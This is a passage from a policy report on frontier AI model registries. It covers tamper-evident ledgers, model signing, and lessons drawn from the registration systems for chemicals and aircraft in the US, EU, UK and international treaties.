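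Each field should have its own random value, so that the developer can show an official M's compute without also revealing its test results. Each new entry needs fresh random values, or an unchanged commitment would reveal that the figure had not changed. The developer and the registry should both keep the random values, because without them nobody can show that a record matches its commitment.

### Model M on a ledger

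Suppose the federation of New York, California and the EU adds a transparency log with outside witnesses.

| Date | What the operator adds | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | A commitment to the EU notification, without M's name | That officials received something |
| 1 July 2027 | M's identifier, name and release date; separate commitments to its compute, test results and security | That the developer has registered M |
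| October 2027 | An entry for the fine-tuned version, linked to the July entry, with new commitments | That M has a new version |
| November 2027 | A commitment to the incident report, without M's name | That officials received something |

Even an unnamed entry could reveal M's existence in February. Few firms train models this large, so a rival who saw an entry appear just after a developer's new data centre opened might guess that the developer had registered a model. The operator can prevent this by adding one entry every week, whether or not anyone has filed. Each entry would be the root of a small tree of commitments, padded with random dummy values so that nobody could count the filings.

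The ledger becomes useful in November, after the cyberattack in which a patient dies. A California official wants to know whether the developer's tests had shown that M could carry out such attacks. The developer provides the random value and the test report it completed in June. The official computes the commitment from them, checks it against the July entry, and asks for an inclusion proof. If the developer has deleted an embarrassing page since June, the hashes won't match.

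A ledger would also help with New York's transparency reports, which developers can edit on their own websites. If developers had to log the hash of each version when they published it, a journalist could download the current file and compare its hash with the first one logged to see whether the report had changed. Developers would have to publish each report as a fixed file, because altering a web page's layout can change its hash.

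### Signing the model itself

The ledger could also identify M's weights. Developers can already do this with model signing. The developer uses a secret key to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed.

A large model consists of many files, including weights, settings and the program that splits text into tokens. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends hashing each file, listing the hashes in one document, called a manifest, and signing it. A user who downloads only some of the files can then check just those, and computers can hash the files in parallel. The developer should sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before its release.

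The coalition, an industry group, distinguishes three claims that a signature can support:

- this is the file that the signer produced
- the signer made it by a particular process from particular inputs
- it has a certain property, such as a score on a test

A signature ties each claim to a named party, who may still be wrong or lying. The coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

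This technology is already in use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, after a year of work by engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says that the software handles models of any format and size. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

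Signers can also use Sigstore, a free signing service for software. Sigstore keeps a transparency log of signatures and signers' identities, which verification software checks (*Sentry*, 2025). Developers of downloadable models can therefore already use a public ledger to record who signed which files, but no official decides what they must put in it.

Signing helps much less with M, because its developer sells access without handing over the files. A hospital has no weights to hash and can't tell if the developer has switched it to a cheaper model. In an individual draft from 2026, Sharif proposes signing every answer with a key tied to a specific running copy of the model, but customers would still depend on the developer to link the keys to the right models.

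An inspector inside the developer's data centre could, however, use the hash of M's weights to confirm that the model in use was the one that had been tested. If a thief later posted M's weights online unchanged, officials could match them to the ledger in minutes.

### What a ledger can't do

A ledger shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. If M's developer had entered 3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, every proof would still succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says it is a common misconception that recording a model's history on a blockchain makes it trustworthy, and argues that publishing a hash of the weights gives even less assurance. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of model cards, the descriptions that developers write of their own models. A ledger also can't reveal a model that nobody registered,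 so officials need other ways to find false and missing records.

Logging does make lying riskier. A developer that entered a false figure can't later claim that it filed the right one, and the signed entry would be evidence against it in court. This is useful in New York, where the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A hash also identifies an exact file rather than a model in the everyday sense. Changing one of M's weights by a tiny amount would leave its behaviour the same but give it a new hash. Fine-tuning the model also changes the hash, as does compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. After the October update, the two hashes would not show that the versions were related, so the developer would have to declare the link, as in the blockchain proposal's "parent" field. Someone who wanted to disguise a stolen copy of M could change a few weights, so a ledger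 of hashes can confirm that a file matches a registered one but can't rule out that a non-matching file was derived from it.

Published data can't be withdrawn. If the operator put an employee's phone number or a dangerous test result in an entry, removing it would break the proofs, and other people would already have copies. The safest rule is to log only identifiers, dates and commitments, and keep everything else in ordinary databases. Officials could then delete a record and its random value when the law required it. The commitment would remain in the ledger, but nobody could use it to recover the record's contents.

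## What do chemical registries show about secrecy and shared data?

Since the 1970s, chemical regulators have published some details and kept others secret, as registrars of frontier AI models would also have to do. The United States keeps one national list, part of which is confidential. The EU requires competing companies to file jointly with a single agency, and Britain had to build its own system after leaving the EU's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments file declarations with an international body that sends inspectors to check them.

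### The American inventory

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep an inventory of chemicals that companies make, process or import in the United States. A chemical that isn't on the inventory is legally new, and a company must normally notify EPA at least 90 days before making or importing it. EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* gives a total of 86,862 chemicals in mid-2025, of which 42,578 were in active use.

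A chemical's name can be a trade secret, because a rival who knows exactly what a product contains may be able to copy it. EPA therefore keeps a master file with every exact identity and publishes a version that lists the secret chemicals only by a serial number and a generic name. The company writes the generic name, which must describe the chemical's structure without revealing the secret part. For example, the company might write "halogenated" where the real name specifies chlorine.

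A company that can't find its chemical in the public version can't tell whether the chemical is new or listed confidentially. It can ask EPA, but the company must first show a genuine intention to make or import the substance, according to *US EPA Releases August 2025 TSCA Inventory Update* by the consultancy H2 Compliance. This requirement stops rivals from testing guesses against the confidential list.

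A hidden list would serve a narrower purpose for AI models than for chemicals. Two companies can independently make the same chemical, so each needs to know whether it is already listed, but two firms will not produce the same model by accident. The main reason to hide a model would be to conceal its training run before release. Generic names would also protect models less well than chemicals. A secret chemical is hard to pick out among tens of thousands, whereas "a language model trained with more than 10^26 operations" could describe only a few dozen models, and rivals could probably guess whose it was.

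### Naming things that have no fixed formula

Many industrial chemicals have no single formula. Petroleum products, for instance, are mixtures whose exact contents vary from batch to batch. EPA marks such a substance as having unknown or variable composition and, if the name is too vague, adds a written definition, which often states the source material and how the manufacturer processes it.

This approach suits AI models better than an exact hash, which changes whenever a developer adjusts the weights. M's entry could define it as the model that its developer trained from February to May 2027, together with later versions made by fine-tuning the same weights with up to 10 percent more computing. The October version, at 3.3 × 10^26 operations, would fall just inside that definition. The entry could list each version's hash below the definition, for readers who need to identify an exact file.

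Defining a model by its origin still doesn't show how it behaves. Two batches of a petroleum product are similar enough to share the same safety advice, but a small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Officials would need a rule requiring a new entry whenever a model's tested capabilities or safeguards change, however little computing the change took.

EPA also gives a code to each chemical whose identity it has agreed to keep secret. Under a policy EPA developed after the 2016 reform of the act, the code contains the year of the secrecy claim and a number, as in UID–2019–00001, and reveals nothing about the chemical. If the secrecy later ends, EPA keeps the code on the entry so readers can connect the newly public name with older documents that used only the code.

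A model registry could copy this almost unchanged. The federated identifier proposed earlier begins with the developer's Legal Entity Identifier, so anyone who saw an unreleased model's identifier could tell who developed it. A neutral code would avoid that. The registry could add the developer's identifier on the day of release and keep the neutral code, so that an incident report from March would still lead to M in July.

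### Making companies justify secrecy

Before 2016, companies could mark most information as confidential without explaining why, and the protection usually had no end date. That year, Congress passed the Lautenberg Act, which requires companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they file them. EPA then has 90 days to review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification.

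By 1 April 2025 EPA had received 25,027 cases that were subject to review, as EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* shows ("CBI" is confidential business information). One case can contain several claims. EPA had issued final decisions on 10,693:

| Decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all the claims reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
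| Denied all the claims reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases, and 6,241 turned out to need no decision. That leaves about 7,500 cases. EPA's page lists 17,364 cases as still under review, which must be a mistake, because adding them to the closed cases would bring the total to almost 35,000.

The agency was far more lenient at first. By June 2019 it had approved all the claims in 523 cases and denied all of them in only 5, according to figures reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, complained that EPA had used the same sentence to explain 608 approvals, so outsiders couldn't tell what kind of information it had agreed to hide. The later rise in denials may reflect stricter reviews, but EPA also changed its counting method in 2021, and a denial can result from poor paperwork rather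 than an undeserved claim.

Even so, companies lost at least part of their claim in 39 percent of the decided cases. If AI developers over-claim secrecy at a similar rate, a registry that accepted their redactions without review would hide a lot of information that should legally be public. New York's law lets developers redact their own transparency reports without requiring an official to approve each redaction.

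Reviewing secrecy claims takes staff, and EPA has struggled to keep up. Judging by EPA's successive totals, it received 1,948 new cases and closed 1,437 between October 2024 and April 2025, so the backlog grew by about 500. A separate review of older secret chemical identities was due in February 2024, but EPA extended the deadline twice, to February 2026. EPA attributed the delays to the number of claims, which covered more than 4,805 chemicals, and to computer problems caused partly by very large files.

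Officials running a frontier model registry would have far fewer secrecy claims to review than EPA, which has decided about 1,200 cases in an average year. If developers registered 30 models a year and claimed secrecy for ten fields in each, officials would have 300 claims to decide. Those claims would be harder to judge, though. A chemist can often tell whether a competitor could work out a formula from the product, but few officials could say whether publishing a model's training data mix would help the developer's rivals.

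### Secrets with an end date

The reform also limited most secrecy claims to ten years, and the first ones reached that limit on 22 June 2026. The process has four steps:

1. EPA warns the company at least 60 days before the claim expires.
2. The company asks for an extension at least 30 days before the expiry date and explains why it still needs secrecy.
3. EPA reviews the request and can grant up to ten more years.
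4. If the company doesn't ask in time, EPA may publish the information without further notice.

EPA's first list of expiring confidentiality claims had 294 entries, according to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). The law firm Steptoe reports that EPA expects expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

EPA must review every request to extend a confidentiality claim, although it can review just a sample of many new claims. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that the information stays secret if the agency sends its expiration warning late or doesn't finish a review on time. A backlog therefore favours the companies that asked for extensions. Releasing the information whenever EPA was late would be unfair to companies that had met their obligations, but a model registry could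 limit the benefit of delay by sending claims still undecided after a set date to an independent reviewer.

According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, secrecy claims for some information never expire, including manufacturing processes, customers, exact production volumes and the full composition of mixtures. Claims for a chemical's identity all expire together, ten years after the first approved claim by any company. If one company claimed secrecy for a chemical in 2017 and another in 2025, both claims would expire in 2027. Without this shared date, each new claim could keep the name secret for another decade.

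Ten years is much too long to keep most facts about an AI model secret. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight or nine months, matching M after ten years would take about 3 × 10^22 operations or less, under a hundredth of the EU's threshold. M's training compute would by then be mainly of historical interest. A limit of one or two years, with a possible extension, would make more sense for size and compute.

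Publishing a dangerous training technique could do more harm in 2037 than in 2027, because more people can afford to use it as computing becomes more efficient. The registry should therefore record whether each secrecy claim protects a commercial interest or public safety. Commercial claims could expire on a fixed date, while officials could periodically review safety claims and renew them for as long as the danger lasts.

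### One dossier per substance in the EU

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has applied since 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The amount of safety data required increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies must produce the data themselves, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often has to order a company to run tests.

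Companies that register the same substance have to file jointly. One company, the lead registrant, submits a dossier of shared data on the substance's properties and dangers. The others refer to that dossier and separately submit their own names, tonnages and uses. Before filing, the companies agree on a description of the substance that sets how much its composition may vary between producers.

The companies also share the costs, and the law requires the shares to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. A company that has already paid for a test on vertebrate animals must let later registrants use the results in return for a share of the cost, so that nobody repeats the test. Competitors can give sensitive details to an independent trustee instead of to one another. Twelve years after a study is submitted, other registrants can use it without paying.

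A company can file some data separately if filing jointly would cost too much, expose commercial secrets or commit it to data it disagrees with. In its summary of ECHA's latest five-year report, the consultancy CIRS Group lists these opt-outs and the expiry of data protection among the system's problems.

ECHA publishes much of each dossier, including the substance's hazard classification and the results of safety studies. A company can ask it to withhold certain items, such as study summaries, but must justify the request and pay a fee. ECHA normally keeps precise tonnages, detailed uses and customer relationships secret, though it may disclose them in an emergency. The main hazard information is therefore public, and American law likewise gives little confidentiality protection to health and safety studies. Test results for AI models are harder to publish in full because they can include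 methods for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, which attackers could use.

Joint filing would rarely suit frontier models, since each normally has one developer, but it would help with models that several firms build on. If five companies fine-tuned the same open-weight model, the original developer could file one record on the model's training and known dangers, and each of the five would report only its own changes and tests. The companies could share the cost of testing the base model, provided that the agreement didn't let established firms overcharge newcomers.

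The developer of an open-weight model may be abroad and may not want to file anything. REACH also deals with this problem in chemicals, by requiring importers to register a substance when the foreign maker doesn't. Under a similar rule for AI, the first company to sell services based on the model would file the shared record, although it might know little about how the developer trained the model.

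### Incomplete dossiers

ECHA first checks only that a dossier is complete. Later checks assess the quality of the data, and the results have been poor.

In 2015, ECHA examined 107 dossiers for high-tonnage chemicals that might be dangerous. For most of them, it couldn't tell whether the chemical was of concern, because data on at least one important property were missing, the Swiss foundation Food Packaging Forum reported. Companies had often skipped standard tests without a good reason. In 2016, ECHA completed 183 checks and asked for more information in 168 of them, or 92 percent, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

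These rates exaggerate the overall problem because ECHA deliberately looks for dossiers likely to have gaps. A 2018 German government study gives a fairer measure because it examined the chemicals made in the largest quantities without picking out suspicious ones. It found that only 31 percent had compliant registrations, a figure the Food Packaging Forum also reported. Some of the rest clearly failed, and others needed closer study.

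The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent. Between 2009 and 2025, the agency reviewed 16,100 dossiers covering 2,380 substances (CIRS Group, *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*). Most of these dossiers had been public for years before anyone judged their quality.

Companies also update their dossiers slowly. ECHA received 45,189 updates in five years, or about one every eleven years for each of its roughly 100,000 registrations. ECHA's 2026 report lists late updates among the obstacles to evaluating chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

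Old chemical data are often still useful because the substance has not changed, but an AI record becomes misleading much sooner. M has a new version three months after its release and a larger successor after nine months, so a record that nobody updates for a year would describe a model that customers may no longer be using. A model registry would have to check filings within weeks, which would be possible only because it would receive so few. REACH shows that requiring companies to submit data doesn't guarantee that the data are adequate.

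### Britain leaves the shared registry

On 1 January 2021, Britain replaced REACH with its own version, run by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), while Northern Ireland stayed under the EU rules. HSE lost access to ECHA's full database, which covered more than 20,000 substances. It could still read the summaries on ECHA's public website, but the underlying studies belonged to the companies that had paid for them.

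The British government carried over the EU registrations of British companies, which could keep selling as long as they sent HSE some basic details. Companies that had bought chemicals from EU suppliers, and so had never needed to register, became importers and had to notify HSE. Both groups then had several years to submit full data, with the earliest deadlines for the largest quantities and most dangerous chemicals.

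Most of the data already existed, but many companies had bought only the right to use them for an EU registration. To reuse a study in Britain, they had to negotiate again, often with groups of competitors led from another country, and pay again. The government's central estimate of the total cost to industry was about £2 billion, within a range of £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion, and very little of that would have paid for new data on chemicals.

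The government responded by postponing the deadlines:

| | First deadline | Second deadline | Third deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| After the change in 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| Proposed in July 2025 | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 |

Under the 2025 proposal, HSE would receive the first full sets of data almost nine years after Britain left the EU system. The government also worked on a cheaper form of registration that would require less data on hazards and more on how people in Britain use each chemical.

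Most of the dossiers HSE had received by the end of 2025 "contained little data", according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. HSE therefore concentrated on substances that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021, because their registrants had to submit full data. It completed checks on 13 dossiers in 2025, six of which led to draft decisions, and had 19 more under way. In the same year, ECHA carried out 190 full compliance checks, which covered more than 1,170 dossiers.

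Britain gained the power to set its own rules, and a British regulator could in time ask for information better suited to British conditions. But Britain gave up the shared data before it started collecting replacements, so for years it had a list of chemicals with little data about them.

Splitting an AI registry would probably cost much less, because M's developer owns its test results and could send the same file to a second office in an afternoon. The British problem would return if the information came from someone else, such as a private evaluator whose contract covered only one regulator, or a government laboratory that had tested M in secret. Contracts for such tests should let any member of the registry use the results, including a member that later leaves.

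The delay would do far more harm than the cost. A chemical on sale in 2021 will probably still be on sale in 2029, but M will be obsolete long before a nine-year transition ends. Britain had to negotiate over data after it had decided to leave, when the EU had little reason to be generous. The members of an AI federation should therefore agree from the start that anyone who leaves can keep its copies of the others' basic records.

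### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Soon after joining, each had to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and then destroy them under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations. In July 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

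Members also declare parts of their civilian chemical industry every year, because many ingredients of weapons have ordinary uses. Companies report to a national authority, which reports to the OPCW. The convention sorts the chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them:

| Group | Examples | When a state must declare a plant | When inspectors may visit routinely |
|---|---|---|---|
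| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, novichok agents | Nearly all production, which may only be for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | At any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times that amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
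| Other organic chemicals | A wide range of industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes a year |

A state classifies its own information as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". OPCW staff see only what they need for their work. Members can still obtain one another's declarations, because each wants assurance that the others are complying. The OPCW has no equivalent of EPA's review, so nothing stops a state from choosing a higher classification than the information deserves.

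Inspectors compare a plant with its declaration, look at its equipment and records, and check that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carried out 241 of these industrial inspections in 2019. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. No state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because the accusation would be so serious.

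A state facing a challenge inspection may protect secrets unrelated to the convention by covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. Limiting the analysis would also suit AI well. An inspector could test M with an agreed set of questions on the developer's computers and learn only whether its score exceeded a limit, without seeing the weights or the answers.

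Chemical declarations, like nuclear accounts, can be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors then found chemical traces and equipment that didn't match its declaration. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly over the next decade, but the OPCW still couldn't confirm that it was accurate and complete.

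A list of named chemicals can also fall behind. When attackers used a novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the substance wasn't on any schedule. Members agreed to add this family of agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The attack was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and the schedules determine only what states must routinely declare.

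AI law would need the same separation, since a new model can appear and go out of use within 27 months. A compute threshold works like a schedule by setting which developers must file routinely. Officials also need a general power to demand a filing when a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, as the European Commission can when it classifies a smaller model as having systemic risk. A list of named dangerous models would be a poor basis for declarations, because a developer could fine-tune and rename a model faster than governments could meet to update the list.

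### The break-in at the American chemical security agency

Another American registry recorded which sites held dangerous chemicals and how the sites protected them from terrorists. Companies filed this information online through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into the system through an Ivanti remote access device and installed a program that allowed further entry. CISA had issued an emergency order about weaknesses in Ivanti's devices on 19 January. It told the companies concerned about the intrusion in June.

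CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it couldn't rule out access to:

- surveys of the dangerous chemicals at each site, including their amounts
- assessments of each site's weak points
- the sites' security plans
- personal details, such as dates of birth and passport numbers, of people whom companies had submitted for checks against a terrorist watch list
- accounts of the system's users

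The files were encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's level of access wasn't enough to get the keys. Encryption may well have prevented a disaster, but it doesn't help if an intruder takes over the account of an official who is allowed to read the files. A model registry would therefore also need to limit how many records one account can open.

The intrusion strengthens the case for leaving M's security details with its developer until officials ask for them. Changing the security plan wouldn't help if someone had already used the leaked plan to steal the weights, because the thief could keep running M indefinitely.

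CISA still held the files even though Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, six months before the break-in. The agency could no longer inspect sites or require new filings, but a thief could still have used the old security plans because chemical plants rarely change location.

President Biden's reporting order for AI developers ended just as abruptly, so a law creating a model registry should say what happens to the records if the registry closes. The basic facts, such as a model's name, developer and compute, should pass to another public body. The registry office should destroy its copies of security details within a few weeks, once the developers have confirmed that they hold the originals.

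## What do aircraft registers show about national record-keeping?

An airliner can cross five countries in a day, and each of them needs to know whose aircraft it is and who vouches for its safety. Governments solved this problem in 1944 with a treaty rather than a world register. Each country keeps its own register, and the treaty determines which country's entry counts.

### One nationality for each aircraft

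The treaty is the Chicago Convention, which the United Nations published as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, oversees the convention and sets detailed standards under it. The convention came into force in April 1947 and had 193 parties by January 2022, according to ICAO's *Consideration of Other Items on the General Work Programme* (2022).

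The rules on registration are short:

- An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it.
- It can't have a valid registration in two countries at once, though it can move from one register to another.
- Each country decides under its own laws which aircraft to register.
- An aircraft on an international flight must display its nationality and registration marks.
- A country must tell any other member, on request, who owns a particular aircraft on its register.

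Anyone can tell from an aircraft's registration mark which national register to check. Marks on American aircraft begin with N, on Irish ones with EI and on San Marino's with T7. The mark changes when an aircraft moves to another register, but the manufacturer's serial number stays the same.

Registering an aircraft also makes a country responsible for its safety. That country issues or approves the airworthiness certificate and the pilots' licences, and other ICAO members must accept these documents if the country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. The crew carry the documents on board, so officials can inspect them on landing or departure without access to a foreign database.

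If an aircraft has a fatal accident abroad, the country where it happened investigates. The country of registration can send observers, and the investigators must give it their findings. New York would have no such duty to send the EU its report on model M's cyberattack.

The Chicago Convention does not cover military, customs and police aircraft. A similar treaty on AI would probably exclude models that armed forces use, so its registries might omit some of the most dangerous systems.

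### What ICAO compiles

ICAO receives only part of the information in national registers. Members must send it the data they can provide on who owns and controls aircraft that regularly fly abroad, but not on those that fly only domestically. ICAO shares this data with other members on request.

Members have not always reported well. ICAO's *Implementation of Article 21* records a suggestion that better reporting would make aircraft easier to transfer between countries. A task force then drafted a model certificate of deregistration, which the ICAO Council approved in March 2022. The certificate lets a country confirm that an aircraft has left its old register before registering it.

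AI registries would need a similar document if a firm sold a model to a firm in another country. Without it, the two countries could list the same model under different owners, even if both followed their own rules.

### One world record of financial claims

Airlines lease many of their aircraft or borrow money to buy them, and lenders want to know who else has a claim on the same plane. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 created one worldwide electronic record of these claims, the International Registry. *Establishment of an International Registry* (1999), by ICAO officials, discussed its legal and financial design seven years before it opened.

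The registry ranks claims by when they were registered. Suppose a bank lends an airline money against a plane on Monday but doesn't register its claim. A second bank lends against the same plane on Tuesday and registers at once, and the first bank registers on Wednesday. If the airline goes bankrupt, the second bank's claim ranks first, even if that bank knew about Monday's loan.

The registry doesn't check whether a claim is true. Both parties to a loan have to consent to the entry, but the operator has no duty to check that the consent is valid. Courts settle any disputes. This works fairly well because an entry is mainly a warning, and the next lender has a strong reason to investigate before lending.

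| | National aircraft registers | International Registry |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry records | An aircraft's nationality and owner | A financial claim on an aircraft or engine |
| Who keeps it | Each country | A contractor, Aviareto, under the ICAO Council |
| Countries taking part | 193 | 86 |
| How it identifies an aircraft | Nationality and registration marks | Manufacturer, model and serial number |
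| Why people file | They can't fly abroad without it | Late filers lose their place in the queue |

Aviareto, an Irish company, began its fifth five-year term on 1 March 2026, according to ICAO's *Work Programme of the Organization in the Legal Field* (2025). The ICAO Council limits the company's power by approving its fees and deciding every five years whether to reappoint it.

Governments rarely need to chase lenders for filings, because a lender that delays risks its own money. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, registering mainly saves a developer from penalties. A legislature could copy the Cape Town Convention's incentive by letting a developer enforce its sales contracts for a model only from the day it registered the model. The developer would then want to register before the first sale.

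### What American auditors found

The United States has the largest aircraft register, with about 300,000 entries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it, and auditors have criticised it for years.

In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general published *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety*. Auditors found that 37 of 68 registrations, drawn at random from a group of 10,292, were incomplete, the Washington Examiner reported in *FAA pilot, aircraft register full of holes*. From this they estimated that about 5,600 aircraft with noncitizen owners, or 54 percent, had incomplete records, AIN reported in *DOT IG* (2013). Because the sample was small, the true number could have been from about 4,400 to 6,800.

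The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the register again in *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020). It found that the FAA generally took applicants' word for who they were, whether they were eligible and whether they owned the aircraft. Staff checked that the forms were complete and consistent, but not that they were true. GAO's analysis of the records found that:

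- about 25,000 addresses, or 9 percent, didn't match postal records
- more than 2,000 entries gave only a mail drop, although the rules require a physical address
- more than 17,000 registrations had at least one of five warning signs, such as an owner under US sanctions
- one company's five aircraft stayed on the register until 2019, although the FAA had revoked their registrations in 1971

GAO stressed that a warning sign doesn't prove fraud, and about 90 percent of the 17,000 had only one. But its case studies show that unchecked forms can let fraud through. One applicant registered an aircraft to a company with two members, using a stolen identity for the first and "John Doe" for the second. The entry lasted about a year, until drug investigators looked into it. In another case, an aircraft broker forged papers for more than 20 planes and used the FAA's certificates to get a $3 million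 bank loan. One of the real owners couldn't fly his plane for two years.

The FAA had little money for checking applications. The registration fee has been $5 since 1964, so the 71,000 applications the agency received in 2018 would have brought in about $355,000. New York's plan to charge large AI developers the whole cost of its register avoids this problem.

Reform of the US aircraft register has been slow. Congress told the FAA in 1988 to collect driver's licence numbers from individual owners, but in 2005 the agency dropped the idea as too burdensome. GAO made 15 recommendations in 2020, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Congress ordered the agency in 2024 to carry them out. According to GAO, by December 2025 the FAA had completed four, and the rule that would let it collect more details about owners was still under internal review.

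FAA officials told GAO that the law directed them to register eligible aircraft but didn't require them to verify what applicants wrote. An AI registry's staff should have a legal duty to confirm every developer's identity in person. They could do this because they would have far fewer applicants than the FAA.

### Hidden owners and registers of convenience

Only US citizens, permanent residents, government bodies and certain companies can register an aircraft in the United States. A foreign owner can lawfully avoid this restriction by transferring legal title to an American trustee, often a bank, which registers the plane as its owner. GAO counted about 3,300 such trusts in 2018. Another 4,200 aircraft belonged to American companies that had transferred shareholders' voting rights to US trustees to meet the citizenship test.

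These arrangements are legal and common, but they can hide the person who controls the aircraft. In one case, the FAA's files showed a bank acting for a company in the British Virgin Islands, with a post office box in Switzerland and two illegible signatures. The actual owner was a wealthy foreign national, who gave up the plane to the US government in 2019 under an agreement that made no finding of wrongdoing.

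AI developers could use the same structures. New York will ask privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and a firm might name a trustee. The state should also ask who benefits from each holding and who controls the votes.

Owners can also choose which country to register their aircraft in. A register of convenience accepts aircraft whose owners or operators have little connection with the country. Before 2022, Irish leasing companies owned 515 aircraft in Russia's fleet, worth about $10 billion, and had registered them in Ireland and Bermuda, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022).

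Registers that list aircraft operated abroad can be strict. Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft flown by Russian airlines on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Distance is the larger problem, because Bermuda's inspectors can't easily visit a plane based in Moscow. An amendment to the Chicago Convention lets the country of registration transfer its safety duties to the operator's country, but this works only while the two countries cooperate.

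A small country could likewise attract AI developers with quick, cheap registration while their computers stayed elsewhere. ICAO members do not have to accept a foreign certificate that falls below ICAO's minimum standards, which limits this danger in aviation. Governments have not agreed on such a minimum for testing frontier models, which is another reason for members of a federation to share facts but not findings of compliance.

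### False marks

Some aircraft operators invent a registration. In 2025, San Marino's aviation authority warned ICAO that two MD-83 airliners it had never registered were using San Marino marks. The notice, CAA San Marino's *Safety Critical Information* (2025), uses public flight-tracking websites to trace their journeys.

One of the planes left Jakarta in late April and reached Oman after stops elsewhere in Indonesia and in Thailand, Bangladesh and Pakistan. It disappeared from the tracking sites after taking off from Oman on 2 May, then reappeared over Lagos in June. The other flew from Jakarta to Thailand under an Indonesian registration mark and left the next day under a San Marino one. It disappeared after taking off from Pakistan, and plane spotters later reported it parked in Iran.

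Officials at any of these airports had the right to inspect the aircraft's documents, and a message to San Marino would have exposed the fraud. Either nobody contacted San Marino or nobody acted on its reply. San Marino asked ICAO to tell every member to detain the planes if they landed.

One notice shows that an identifier protects people only if they look it up, though it can't show how common false marks are. Someone could just as easily attach M's registration number to a different model, so a hospital's software should query the registry automatically and confirm that the seller is the developer named there.

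### Russia's second register

After Western sanctions in 2022, foreign leasing companies wanted their aircraft back from Russian airlines. Russia responded with Decree 411, which let airlines add planes leased from owners in countries it considered "unfriendly" to the Russian register without proving that the planes had left their previous register. Russia issued the decree in the same month that the ICAO Council approved its model certificate of deregistration.

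Russia's transport minister said on 22 March that the country had already transferred almost 800 aircraft. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* put the number of leased aircraft at about 450. ICAO has no world register to check either figure against.

Ireland and Bermuda refused to deregister the planes, saying that only the owner could ask them to. Both published lists of the aircraft. Governments could show by matching serial numbers that the Boeing 777 with the Irish mark EI-UNL was also on the Russian register as RA73279. They gave ICAO 20 such examples.

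| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Bermuda suspends airworthiness certificates |
| 7 March | The ICAO Council hears that Russia has asked airlines to re-register leased aircraft |
| 18 March | ICAO puts details of the affected aircraft on a secure website and writes to all members |
| 23 March | Decree 411 takes effect |
| 28 March | ICAO asks Russia how it makes sure that aircraft have left their old registers |
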